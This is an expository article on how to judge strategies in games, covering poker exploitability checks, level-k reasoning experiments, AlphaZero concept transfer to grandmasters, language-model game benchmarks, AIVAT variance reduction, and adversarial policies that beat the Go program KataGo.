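| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Johanson and colleagues describe the first five programs as similar in play, although GS6.IRO did noticeably worse than the others against Rockhopper. But their exploitability ranges from 135 to 318 milliblinds, and Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as a program that nearly tied with it. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds, and professionals aim to win about 50 from a weaker opponent.

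PULPO won the competition's bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against all the other entrants, despite an exploitability of 399. Its developers hadn't tried to approximate an equilibrium. PULPO never randomises, and its strategy has a weaker guarantee but wins more from weak opponents. That made it a good entry for the event, though it would be a poor choice against an opponent who knew its strategy. Johanson and colleagues point out that an opponent without the full strategy would be unlikely to win anything close to the exploitability figure from the least exploitable program, and the same applies to PULPO.

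Later matches against Cepheus show the same mismatch. The University of Alberta's 2008 competition entry had an exploitability of 267 and lost 22.5 milliblinds per hand to Cepheus. Its 2009 entry lost less, 18.9 milliblinds per hand, but was more exploitable, at 441. The developers had built the newer strategy from separately solved fragments, which improved its results in play but guaranteed nothing about the worst case.

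Exact checks have since changed opinions about training methods too. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) found that the specialised methods they tested for games with hidden information did not outperform ordinary reinforcement learning through self-play. They implemented exact exploitability calculations for five large games and compared the methods over 7,000 training runs. Researchers had developed the specialised methods because many believed that ordinary self-play fails in these games.

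Researchers can use the same measure to score work that no person has examined in detail. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exploitability to score game-solving algorithms that a language model helped write. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that fixed test opponents would be a worse measure because a program can score well by exploiting their specific flaws and still be easy to beat.

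### When the game is too large

An exact check is possible only if a computer can go through the whole game. Johanson counts 6.37 × 10^161 decision points in the two-player no-limit hold'em game used in the computer competition since 2010, where each player starts a hand with $20,000 and can bet any whole number of dollars from a minimum up to everything they have. The shortcuts that made limit hold'em manageable help little with a game that large.

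Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore used an opponent that needs less computation, called *local best response*. It uses the program's strategy to calculate the exact probability of each private hand the program might hold. It then chooses its next action as if neither side would bet again. This is often a poor assumption, but the opponent still plays by the rules, so its average winnings can't exceed those of a true best response and are a lower bound on how much the program can lose.

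All four of the competition poker programs tested could lose more than 3,180 milliblinds per hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, the top three programs finished within 24 milliblinds of one another in their matches.

A lower bound can prove that a strategy is weak, but not that it is strong. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that takes full account of its cards but considers only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. When limited to those actions, the local opponent lost 536 milliblinds per hand, so a judge might have concluded that the program was safe. But a full best response with the same actions would have won 90 milliblinds per hand, and the local opponent won 2,403 when it was given 56 bet sizes.

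The result also depends on how well the search is designed. Against one of the older Alberta programs, the local opponent won 619 milliblinds per hand when it could bet from the start. When the researchers made it check or call through the first two rounds, it won 5,062, because it no longer made large bets before learning enough to profit from them.

A judge can try to find a more damaging opponent by training one. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) combines search and reinforcement learning to do this, and its method learned to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game algorithm. But training a strong opponent is much like training a strong player, so this approach brings back some of the original difficulty.

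### When the strategy or the rules are incomplete

The judge also needs the player's probabilities for every situation, including those that rarely arise. If the player is a neural network, the judge can get them by querying it at each decision point. *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a program that learns to play games with hidden information, extracts the program's whole strategy this way before calculating an exact best response. This may be impractical for a slow program. Bowling and colleagues could not calculate the exploitability of PsOpti4, a poker program from 2003, because it takes too long to choose its moves.

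A human player cannot list trillions of probabilities and may not know their own habits. Players also have a reason to keep their strategies secret, because an opponent who learned them could calculate the best response and use it. The judge also has to trust that the player will follow the disclosed strategy, because the result applies only to that strategy.

The rules and payoffs need to be exact as well. To save computation, developers of many poker programs first solve a simplified game that groups similar hands. Johanson and colleagues tracked two such strategies during training. Exploitability in the simplified game is guaranteed to approach zero as training continues, but in the real game it fell quickly and then slowly rose. A judge who checked only the simplified game would have kept approving a strategy that was getting worse in the real one.

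The four-action program in Lisý and Bowling's tests had a similar weakness. An opponent restricted to the program's list of bets could win only 90 milliblinds per hand, but one who used other bet sizes could win thousands. In a war or a negotiation, nobody has a complete list of the opponent's possible actions. The opponent's payoffs may also be private. For example, to calculate a seller's best response to an offer for a used car, a judge must know the lowest price the seller would accept. The judge can still check the offer against a model of the seller, but the result depends on how accurate the model is.

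### More players and longer memories

With three or more players, the usual test for an equilibrium no longer gives a worst-case guarantee, because it only checks whether any one player could gain by changing their own choice. Suppose three friends vote on how to pay a 30-euro restaurant bill. Each votes either to split it equally or for one named person to pay everything, and they split it unless at least two votes name the same person. If all three vote to split, nobody can gain by changing only their own vote, so this is an equilibrium. But any two of them could agree to name the third, who would then pay 30 euros instead of 10.

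Repeated games raise a different difficulty, because the opponent may remember earlier rounds. Theorists often represent such an opponent as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move and the next state for each possible reply. The strategy from the first section, which starts with rock and then throws whatever would have beaten the other player's last throw, needs only three states. The best response is to repeat the sequence paper, rock, scissors, which wins every round.

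Gilboa (1988) found in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* that when the judge knows which machines the opponents are, calculating a best response is relatively easy for a fixed number of players but hard when that number can grow.

Uncertainty about a single opponent is enough to make the problem hard. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) considers an opponent who picks a machine at random. The judge knows the probabilities but not which machine was picked. To reply well, a player has to track the state each possible machine would be in. With 20 three-state machines, there can be up to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Ben-Porath proved that no method can, in general, find a best response in polynomial time, or even decide whether a proposed reply is one. If the number of possible machines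 is known in advance, both problems become manageable.

In games that repeat forever, a judge may know an opponent's strategy completely and still be unable to compute a best response to it. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) studies strategies that a computer can carry out and that have best responses, none of which a computer can carry out. Such strategies exist even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players chooses whether to cooperate. These are extreme cases, and a judge may still be able to find a reply that is good enough. But a complete description of a strategy doesn't always make it easy to check. Checking can also be hard when a short program describes the game but the game is far too large to work through.

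### An equilibrium may still be a bad choice

In general-sum games, the theoretical gap between finding and checking is wider. Chen, Deng and Teng proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that finding an equilibrium in a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method of finding one. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) informally describes the equilibrium problem as being as close to NP-complete as it could be, given that an equilibrium always exists. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

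Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy when all the payoffs fit in a table. As *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains, two strategies form an equilibrium exactly when every move that either player sometimes makes is a best response to the other's strategy. A judge can test this with a few sums for each move.

However, passing the test means much less than it does in a zero-sum game. Suppose the seller of a car would accept 6,000 euros and the buyer would pay up to 9,000, and each writes down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. Both writing 6,100 is an equilibrium, because a buyer who writes less or a seller who writes more loses the deal. Both writing 8,900 is an equilibrium for the same reason, but the buyer gains 2,900 euros from the first and 100 from the second. There's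 even an equilibrium with no sale, in which the buyer writes 5,000 and the seller writes 10,000, because neither can make a sale happen alone without trading at a loss.

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same average result, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that much against any opponent. The buyer who writes 6,100 has no such guarantee. If the seller is playing the 8,900 equilibrium, the buyer gets nothing, even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy. To say whether 6,100 is a good choice, the judge has to predict what the seller will write.

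The judge could ask for a better equilibrium, but that is harder to verify. Finding the equilibrium that gives one player the highest payoff is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves that determining whether a game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties is also NP-hard, even in symmetric two-player games. In a large game, a judge can therefore confirm that a proposed pair of strategies is an equilibrium but may have no practical way to find out whether the players could have done better with another one.

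Game theorists have also proposed stricter definitions to exclude fragile equilibria. A *perfect* equilibrium, for example, must still make sense when players have a small chance of making mistakes. But *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) proves that checking whether a set of strategies meets this definition can be NP-hard with only three players, even if all three always receive the same payoff.

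## Must the judge reason as deeply as the player?

The buyer who wrote down 6,100 euros for the car chose well only if the seller asked for that much or less. Predicting the seller's price is hard because the seller is also predicting the buyer, and may be thinking about what price the buyer expects. Even if the buyer has thought through several rounds of this, experiments on how people reason about each other suggest that a judge can often manage with fewer, but has to know roughly how many rounds the opponents think through.

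Economists describe this kind of thinking with *level-k* models. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and picks at random or takes the most obvious option. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level 0 and plays the best response to that. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is level 1, and so on. In the related *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced in 2004, a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the one directly below.

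### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, measured how far people go. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player guesses two-thirds of that, and in general

level-k guess = 50 × (2/3)^k,

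which gets closer and closer to 0. Everyone guessing 0 is also the only equilibrium. If they all guessed the same higher number, any one of them could win outright by going a little lower.

Nagel ran this version with 67 people in four groups. In the first round, nobody guessed 0, and the average guess was 36.73, which puts the target at about 24.5.

| Reasoning | Guess | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
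| Level 0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| Level 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| Level 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| Level 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 24.5 |

A guess of 22 was therefore very good, but a judge who reasons one step would call it 11 too low, and one who insists on equilibrium would call it 22 too high. The equilibrium guess was about as far from the target as a guess made without thought. Going one step too far was slightly worse than stopping one step too early.

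A judge with the right data doesn't need to retrace anyone's reasoning in this game, because the best guess is two-thirds of the average. The four groups' first-round averages ranged from 32.9 to 39.7, so their targets were between 21.9 and 26.5. Someone who had seen only one group play could have judged the first-round guesses in the other three quite well. But that would not work for every group of players. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) notes that people in such experiments most often reason one or two steps, while advanced game theorists come closer to equilibrium.

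The groups played three more rounds and saw the results after each one. Their guesses fell, but Nagel found little sign that they were reasoning more deeply. The most common choice was still about two steps away from a starting point, which had moved from 50 to the average of the previous round. By the fourth round, the group averages ranged from 3.2 to 16.7. A guess of 11 would have been almost exactly right in one group and five times too high in another, so by then a judge needed to know which group was playing.

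### Asking for 17 shekels

The guessing game requires some arithmetic, which might be what stops people from reasoning further. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) removed that obstacle in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20, the best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on.

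The table shows what 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University asked for. The last column gives the average amount each request would earn against a randomly chosen student from this group, calculated from the shares in the previous column.

| Request | Level | Share in equilibrium | Share of students | Average earnings (shekels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
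| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11–14 | 6–9 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

The best request was 17. A player who reasoned two steps further would have asked for 15 and earned less than one who asked for 20 without thinking. The equilibrium mix would have averaged 20.3 shekels, barely more than the guaranteed 20 from asking for 20, because half of its requests are for 15 or 16.

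The students apparently could have reasoned further. A few wrote that the chain of best responses eventually leads back to 20, but still stopped within three steps. Arad and Rubinstein infer that people stop there because they don't expect others to take more than two steps. If so, stopping at 17 reflects a judgement about the other players, which happened to be correct, rather than a failure of reasoning.

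A small change in the rules can invalidate such a judgement. In a second version, 72 other students could also win the bonus by asking for 20 when the other player asked for 11. This didn't change the equilibrium, but it made 20 more attractive, and 47% of the students asked for 19. A judge who had learned from the first version that 17 is best would have been wrong here, because 18 was the best request and would have averaged 27.4 shekels, compared with 21.4 for 17.

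### More steps do not correct a wrong belief

In the level-k model, each extra step of reasoning replaces one assumption about the opponents with another that may be no more accurate. A judge who reasons to level 5 in the 11–20 game expects to meet level-4 players, who are very rare. Extra depth does no harm in the cognitive hierarchy model, because even a very deep thinker expects to meet many shallow ones. When Arad and Rubinstein fitted that model to their results, it predicted that every player from level 3 upwards would ask for 17.

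Knowing an opponent's level would help a judge, but earlier moves may not reveal it, because different levels can produce the same move. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from bargaining. Suppose two people each claim a share of ten coins and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player should claim the remaining four, and a level-2 player should claim six again. A judge who sees a claim of six can't tell whether the player thought two steps ahead or not at all. The 11–20 game was designed to avoid this problem, but students who asked for an amount from 11 to 16 often said they had guessed.

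The judge still needs some depth, because a correct belief about the opponents is only useful to someone who can calculate the best response to it. In the guessing game this takes one multiplication, but in a long poker hand it can take a lot of work. A judge who can't do that work might be able to follow it if the player explains it.

### Can a weaker judge borrow the player's reasoning?

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether top chess players could learn ideas from AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any person. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its neural network's internal activity on the continuation it preferred with the activity on those it rejected, looking for patterns that separated the two. They called each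 such pattern a concept.

Many of these patterns were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a pattern only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones. They also required AlphaZero's own games to represent the pattern better than games between human grandmasters did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then chose moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

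Together, the four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions at first and in 24 of 51 at the end. All of them improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The study had only four participants, the new positions may have been easier, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the study measured whether people could learn to agree with AlphaZero, not whether they could catch its mistakes.

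The grandmasters' comments suggest that a judge may be able to recognise a good move that they would not have chosen. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further up the board to provoke a pawn move that would weaken the black king, after which the bishop would retreat to the natural square. Because of that weakness, White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster hadn't found this idea, but called it clever after seeing the continuation and explained why it worked.

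The grandmasters sometimes rejected AlphaZero's moves when they couldn't see the continuation. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a position from the final stage in which a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but dismissed it because a rook move seemed to keep Black's extra material. AlphaZero had evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept advancing the pawn. The preprint also reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The grandmasters are among the best players in the world, so a less expert judge would presumably need more help.

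### Why chess is the easier case

A chess explanation can consist of moves and replies that the judge can play out on a board. If the judge suspects that Black has a better reply, they can try it or ask a chess program. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) applies this idea to written explanations, which must recommend a nearly optimal move and support it with accurate lines of play that show why the alternatives are worse. The accuracy of those lines does not depend on who the opponent is.

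A poker player's explanation of a move has to include claims that the judge cannot confirm by examining the game. For example, a player who bluffs with the Jack in Kuhn poker can show the judge every step of the calculation behind the bluff. The judge can verify all of it and still not know whether the opponent calls with the Queen 10% of the time, which would make the bluff right, or 60% of the time, which would make it wrong. The player could add a record of the opponent's earlier hands, but the judge would then have to decide how strong that evidence is.

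Outside tools only partly fill this gap. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), a language model uses figures for the hand's strength and chance of winning to grade another model's reasoning about a poker decision. The grade runs from 0 for intuition to 2 for sound use of probability or game theory. The instructions give "opponent probably bluffing" as an example of intuition. That label is reasonable if the player has no evidence, but a grader that applies it strictly could mark down a player who has read the opponent correctly.

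### How well do language models read opponents?

If people can't judge these moves, developers might use language models instead. Recent tests of models as players suggest the best ones can calculate a good reply to a known strategy, but are much less reliable when they have to infer it.

For *GENSTRAT* (2026), Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues wrote a program that generates new two-player card games with hidden cards. Most of the games have several rounds of betting. Because the games are new, a model can't have memorised how to play them. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 games. Each match was a single deal, and the models remembered nothing from earlier deals.

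In a separate experiment, language models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and other models played against these fixed strategies. Only some players received a description of the strategy they faced. On the same deals, players with the description did better by an average of 0.72 chips per game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). For five games, the researchers could also calculate the best and worst possible replies. The table shows three models' scores on a scale from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best.

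| Model | Opponent's strategy disclosed | Opponent's strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are sampling error. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the strategy, they replied almost perfectly, so their losses in the hidden condition came from not knowing the opponent. No player could have replied perfectly to a strategy it had never seen, so a score below 1 in that condition isn't necessarily a reasoning error. Llama, a much weaker model, scored the same either way and seems to have lacked the ability to use the information. A judge could fail for either reason. The comparison covers only five games and leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

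Zhang and Sarkar gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, some evidence to reason from and tested them on games in which different levels of reasoning lead to different moves. One is a variant of the 11–20 game for five players in a ring. Players at successive levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model can't find the answer by subtracting the same number each time.

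When told how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models replied accurately even when this took ten steps, far more than people normally use. When they instead had to work out the depth themselves and could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, by different amounts in different games. Zhang and Sarkar found that the models' errors came from using the wrong number of steps, not from calculating a best response incorrectly. The past moves included random noise, which may explain some of these errors.

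GENSTRAT also tests models against the equilibrium strategy in 27 games that the researchers solved. The strongest models did almost perfectly, with GPT-6 Astra choosing a move as good as any available in 99.1% of its decisions. But this test can miss exploitable play, since the Kuhn poker player who bluffs with every Jack would also pass it. Shadarevian and colleagues report that the models rarely randomise as an equilibrium player would. They estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from this against the top models, assuming those models otherwise play the equilibrium strategy.

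### Can models judge moves as well as play them?

Most studies measure how well models play. In *PokerSkill* (2026), for example, models play at least 5,000 hands each against the poker program GTO Wizard. It is hard to find tests in which a model rates someone else's move in a game with hidden information and the rating is then compared with the move's true value.

The closest study is *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), in which models judged whole games, estimating the expected payoffs of 121 games to measure how fair each was. Models that reasoned before answering came closer to the game-theoretic values than those that answered immediately, and models trained specifically to reason came closer still. However, a judge can't tell whether the first player's bluff was wise just from knowing that the game favours that player.

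Shadarevian and colleagues used a language model to classify players' reasoning, not to rate their moves. It scored 9,778 written explanations for how much they considered the opponent, the hidden cards and later stages of the game. In games where hidden cards mattered most, players who reasoned more about them tended to win more, and the same was true of planning ahead. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such link, so a judge in these games shouldn't give a move extra credit just because the player discussed what the opponent might be thinking. The link may be missing because a single deal reveals so little about an opponent.

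A direct test would be easy to build from the same materials. In the five games with known best replies, a researcher could show a model one move, with or without the opponent's strategy, and compare its rating with the move's exact value. The results for players suggest that a strong model would rate moves well with the strategy and noticeably worse without it.

Using a second model as the judge may not help much in the harder condition. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models of similar strength give the same answer to identical prompts more often than models from the same company do. A judge about as strong as the player may therefore approve a move because it made the same wrong assumption about the opponent.

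## Do results show who chose well?

A judge who can't follow a player's reasoning, or who might share the player's mistakes, could judge the results instead. The judge then doesn't have to predict the opponent's replies, because a real opponent has made them. However, a single result depends heavily on luck, and even a long winning record only shows how well the player does against the opponents they have faced.

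### How many hands does a poker match need?

In January 2017, the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days. Its developers, Brown and Sandholm (2017), report in *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* that it won by an average of 147 milliblinds per hand, nearly three times the 50 that professionals aim for.

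The match had to be long because single hands vary so much. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, measured a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds, or 13,000 milliblinds, per hand. With 95% confidence, the margin of error on a player's average is therefore

margin of error = 1.96 × 13,000 / √(number of hands).

That uncertainty is about 2,500 milliblinds after 100 hands, 255 after 10,000 and 74 after 120,000. Reducing it to 50 takes about 260,000 hands. The players in this test had smaller stacks than those in the Libratus match, where the uncertainty was probably somewhat greater. An earlier program, Claudico, lost to four professionals by over 90 milliblinds per hand. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the match lasted only 80,000 hands, so the result's statistical significance was borderline.

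Brown and Sandholm give the Libratus result a p-value of 0.0002, which assumes that the hands were independent. The hands weren't entirely independent, because both sides adapted. Each night, Libratus chose about three of its opponents' most common opening-round bet sizes that its strategy handled only roughly, and calculated better replies to them. The result therefore describes a series of slightly different programs, with fewer gaps in the last than in the first.

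### Removing some of the luck

Burch and colleagues designed AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", to get more information from each hand. It requires a record of everyone's cards, the complete strategy of at least one player, and a rough estimate of what each situation is worth.

Kuhn poker shows how it works. Suppose both players use equilibrium strategies, and the first player's strategy is to bet every King and one Jack in three. In one hand, the first player bluffs with the Jack against the Queen. If the opponent folds, the first player wins 1 chip, and if the opponent calls, the first player loses 2. AIVAT adjusts the result in three steps:

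1. It averages over the cards the first player could have held. The opponent saw only a bet and would have replied the same way to a King, which is three times as likely as a Jack to be behind that bet. If the opponent folds, the first player wins 1 chip with either card. If the opponent calls, the average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1. The adjusted result is 1 in both cases.
2. It removes the luck of the deal. The game is worth −0.056 to the first player before the deal and 0.333 once the opponent has received the Queen. The deal therefore contributed 0.389, which AIVAT subtracts.
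3. It removes the luck of the first player's own random choice. Averaged over the Jack and the King, the first player's position was worth 0.333 before the choice and 1 after the bet, so AIVAT subtracts 0.667.

This leaves 1 − 0.389 − 0.667 = −0.056, the first player's true average. In this ideal case every hand gives the same figure, so a judge would need to see only one hand.

In a real game the estimates are imperfect, but Burch and colleagues prove that the errors do not favour either player. Each correction compares the estimate after an event with the average estimate across all the events that could have happened, weighted by their known odds. These corrections average zero over many hands even if the estimates are badly wrong. A judge who is poor at poker can therefore still get an unbiased result from AIVAT, though luck will affect it more than if the estimates were good.

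For no-limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues took their estimates from a very simplified game that did not distinguish between most hands. AIVAT still reduced the standard deviation per hand from 26 chips to 8.1, with a big blind of 2 chips. For a 50-milliblind margin of error, a judge therefore needs roughly 25,000 hands instead of 260,000.

Better estimates further reduce the number of hands needed. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. Using the program's own evaluations as the estimates reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so the same precision required about 44 times fewer hands. The program won 492 milliblinds per hand before the correction and 486 after it. The uncorrected result was just over four standard deviations from zero, and the corrected result was more than 20.

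The correction can change who appears to have won. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, lost chips overall in its main experiment against professionals, but AIVAT showed that it had outplayed them. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, accept that conclusion but use the same 10,000 hands to show how someone could abuse the method. They adjusted the estimates after seeing the results to produce whatever answer they wanted. One set of estimates showed all 14 players winning more than 2,000 milliblinds per hand, which is impossible because players can only win chips that others lose. With other sets, they could make any given player appear to have won or lost, with extremely high statistical confidence either way. They conclude that judges must fix the estimates before seeing the data.

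### A match designed to find weaknesses

AIVAT reduces the effect of luck on results, but it can't make up for opponents who don't try hard or don't know where to look for weaknesses. Sokota and colleagues dealt with this when they arranged for Ataraxos, their Stratego program, to play 20 games against Pim Niemeijer.

They paid Niemeijer $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They told him the program would not adapt to his play, so any weakness he found would still be there in the next game. The games were spread over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this arrangement a large handicap for the program.

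Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If the players had been equally good and the games independent, the probability of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been 17 in 65,536, or about 0.00026. Sokota and colleagues give this figure but warn that the games were far from independent, since Niemeijer could change his approach after each one.

At the 2025 Stratego World Championship, visitors played the program 40 times and won twice. A version for Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces a side instead of 40, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

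This is strong evidence that Ataraxos plays better than any human under normal conditions, but weaker evidence that nobody could find a way to beat it reliably. Niemeijer had only 20 games, and he couldn't see the program's probabilities or try the same position thousands of times.

### Beating KataGo without being good at Go

A change that improves a program's results can also make the program easier to beat. When Brown and Sandholm tested the strategy that Libratus had prepared in advance, it lost to an earlier program by 8 milliblinds per hand. It won by 18 after some adjustments, such as removing moves it rarely made. The margins of error overlap, but Brown and Sandholm say that removing rare moves generally helps against programs that don't adapt, but also makes the strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable.

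The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. Neither player has private information. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, and it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check what move it would make in any position, but could not inspect its network's weights.

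The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the repaired version, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play well above the best human level. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched so much that each move would take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, because it plays Go badly and wins only by exploiting this weakness.

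KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A judge who relied on KataGo's ratings of its own moves would have approved the ones that lost. A strong program can judge a chess or Go move from the position alone, but only if it evaluates that kind of position accurately.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from game records and used it without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win.

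### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded by adding hand-made examples of the ring positions to its training. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against the new version. But with more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at a higher search setting.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and tried two other repairs. In the table, a higher search setting means KataGo looks at more continuations before each move. A setting of 64 is already enough for superhuman play.

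| Version of KataGo | Search setting | Wins for an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91% result came from a different trick. KataGo gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The other attackers in the table used new versions of the ring. People find all the versions about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not learn the general idea from the examples.

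Tseng and colleagues tried to repair KataGo over nine rounds, alternately training an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the attacker. The final KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defence, then won 81% of games against it.

In their third repair, the researchers trained a program with a different type of neural network to test whether KataGo's network design caused the problem. Attackers beat that program with the ring too. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play training, since a program that only plays against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

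These results do not show that a repair is impossible. The attacks became harder to train and worked less often against KataGo with a lot of search. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, so later versions may be more robust.

### Why one rating is not enough

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Game theorists call such a cycle, like the one in rock-paper-scissors, *intransitive*. Some researchers had expected these cycles to become rare among very strong Go players.

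Ratings assume that there are no cycles. The Elo system, which chess and many other games use, gives each player one number and predicts the average score of player A against player B as

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

The attacker wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, so its rating should be about 620 points above KataGo's. If KataGo wins 99% of its games against a certain amateur, its rating should be about 800 points above the amateur's. The attacker would then be about 1,420 points above the amateur and should win 99.97% of their games. It actually loses to amateurs, so no set of ratings for the three players can fit all three results.

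A rating system would still give the attacker a rating, but that rating would depend on whom the attacker played. The attacker would look like the best Go player in the world if it mostly played KataGo, and like a beginner if it mostly played amateurs. A judge should therefore keep the results against different opponents separate, or at least report the worst one alongside the average.

Ratings can mislead even without a cycle. Sokota and colleagues call Elo "useful but flawed" for Stratego because good players have to randomise, which can shrink the margin between them. Player A may do much better than player B against a third opponent, yet beat B only narrowly.

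### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

When a game is too large for an exact best-response calculation, a judge can look for the player's worst result by training an opponent against them. In Timbers and colleagues' method, the player's strategy stays fixed. Before each move, the opponent uses that strategy to calculate the probability of each hand the player might hold. It then samples some of these hands and searches ahead. A neural network learns from the results and guides later searches.

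The opponent's average winnings are again only a lower bound on how much the player can lose. In two small games where Timbers and colleagues could calculate the player's exploitability exactly, their trained opponents achieved between 86% and nearly 100% of it.

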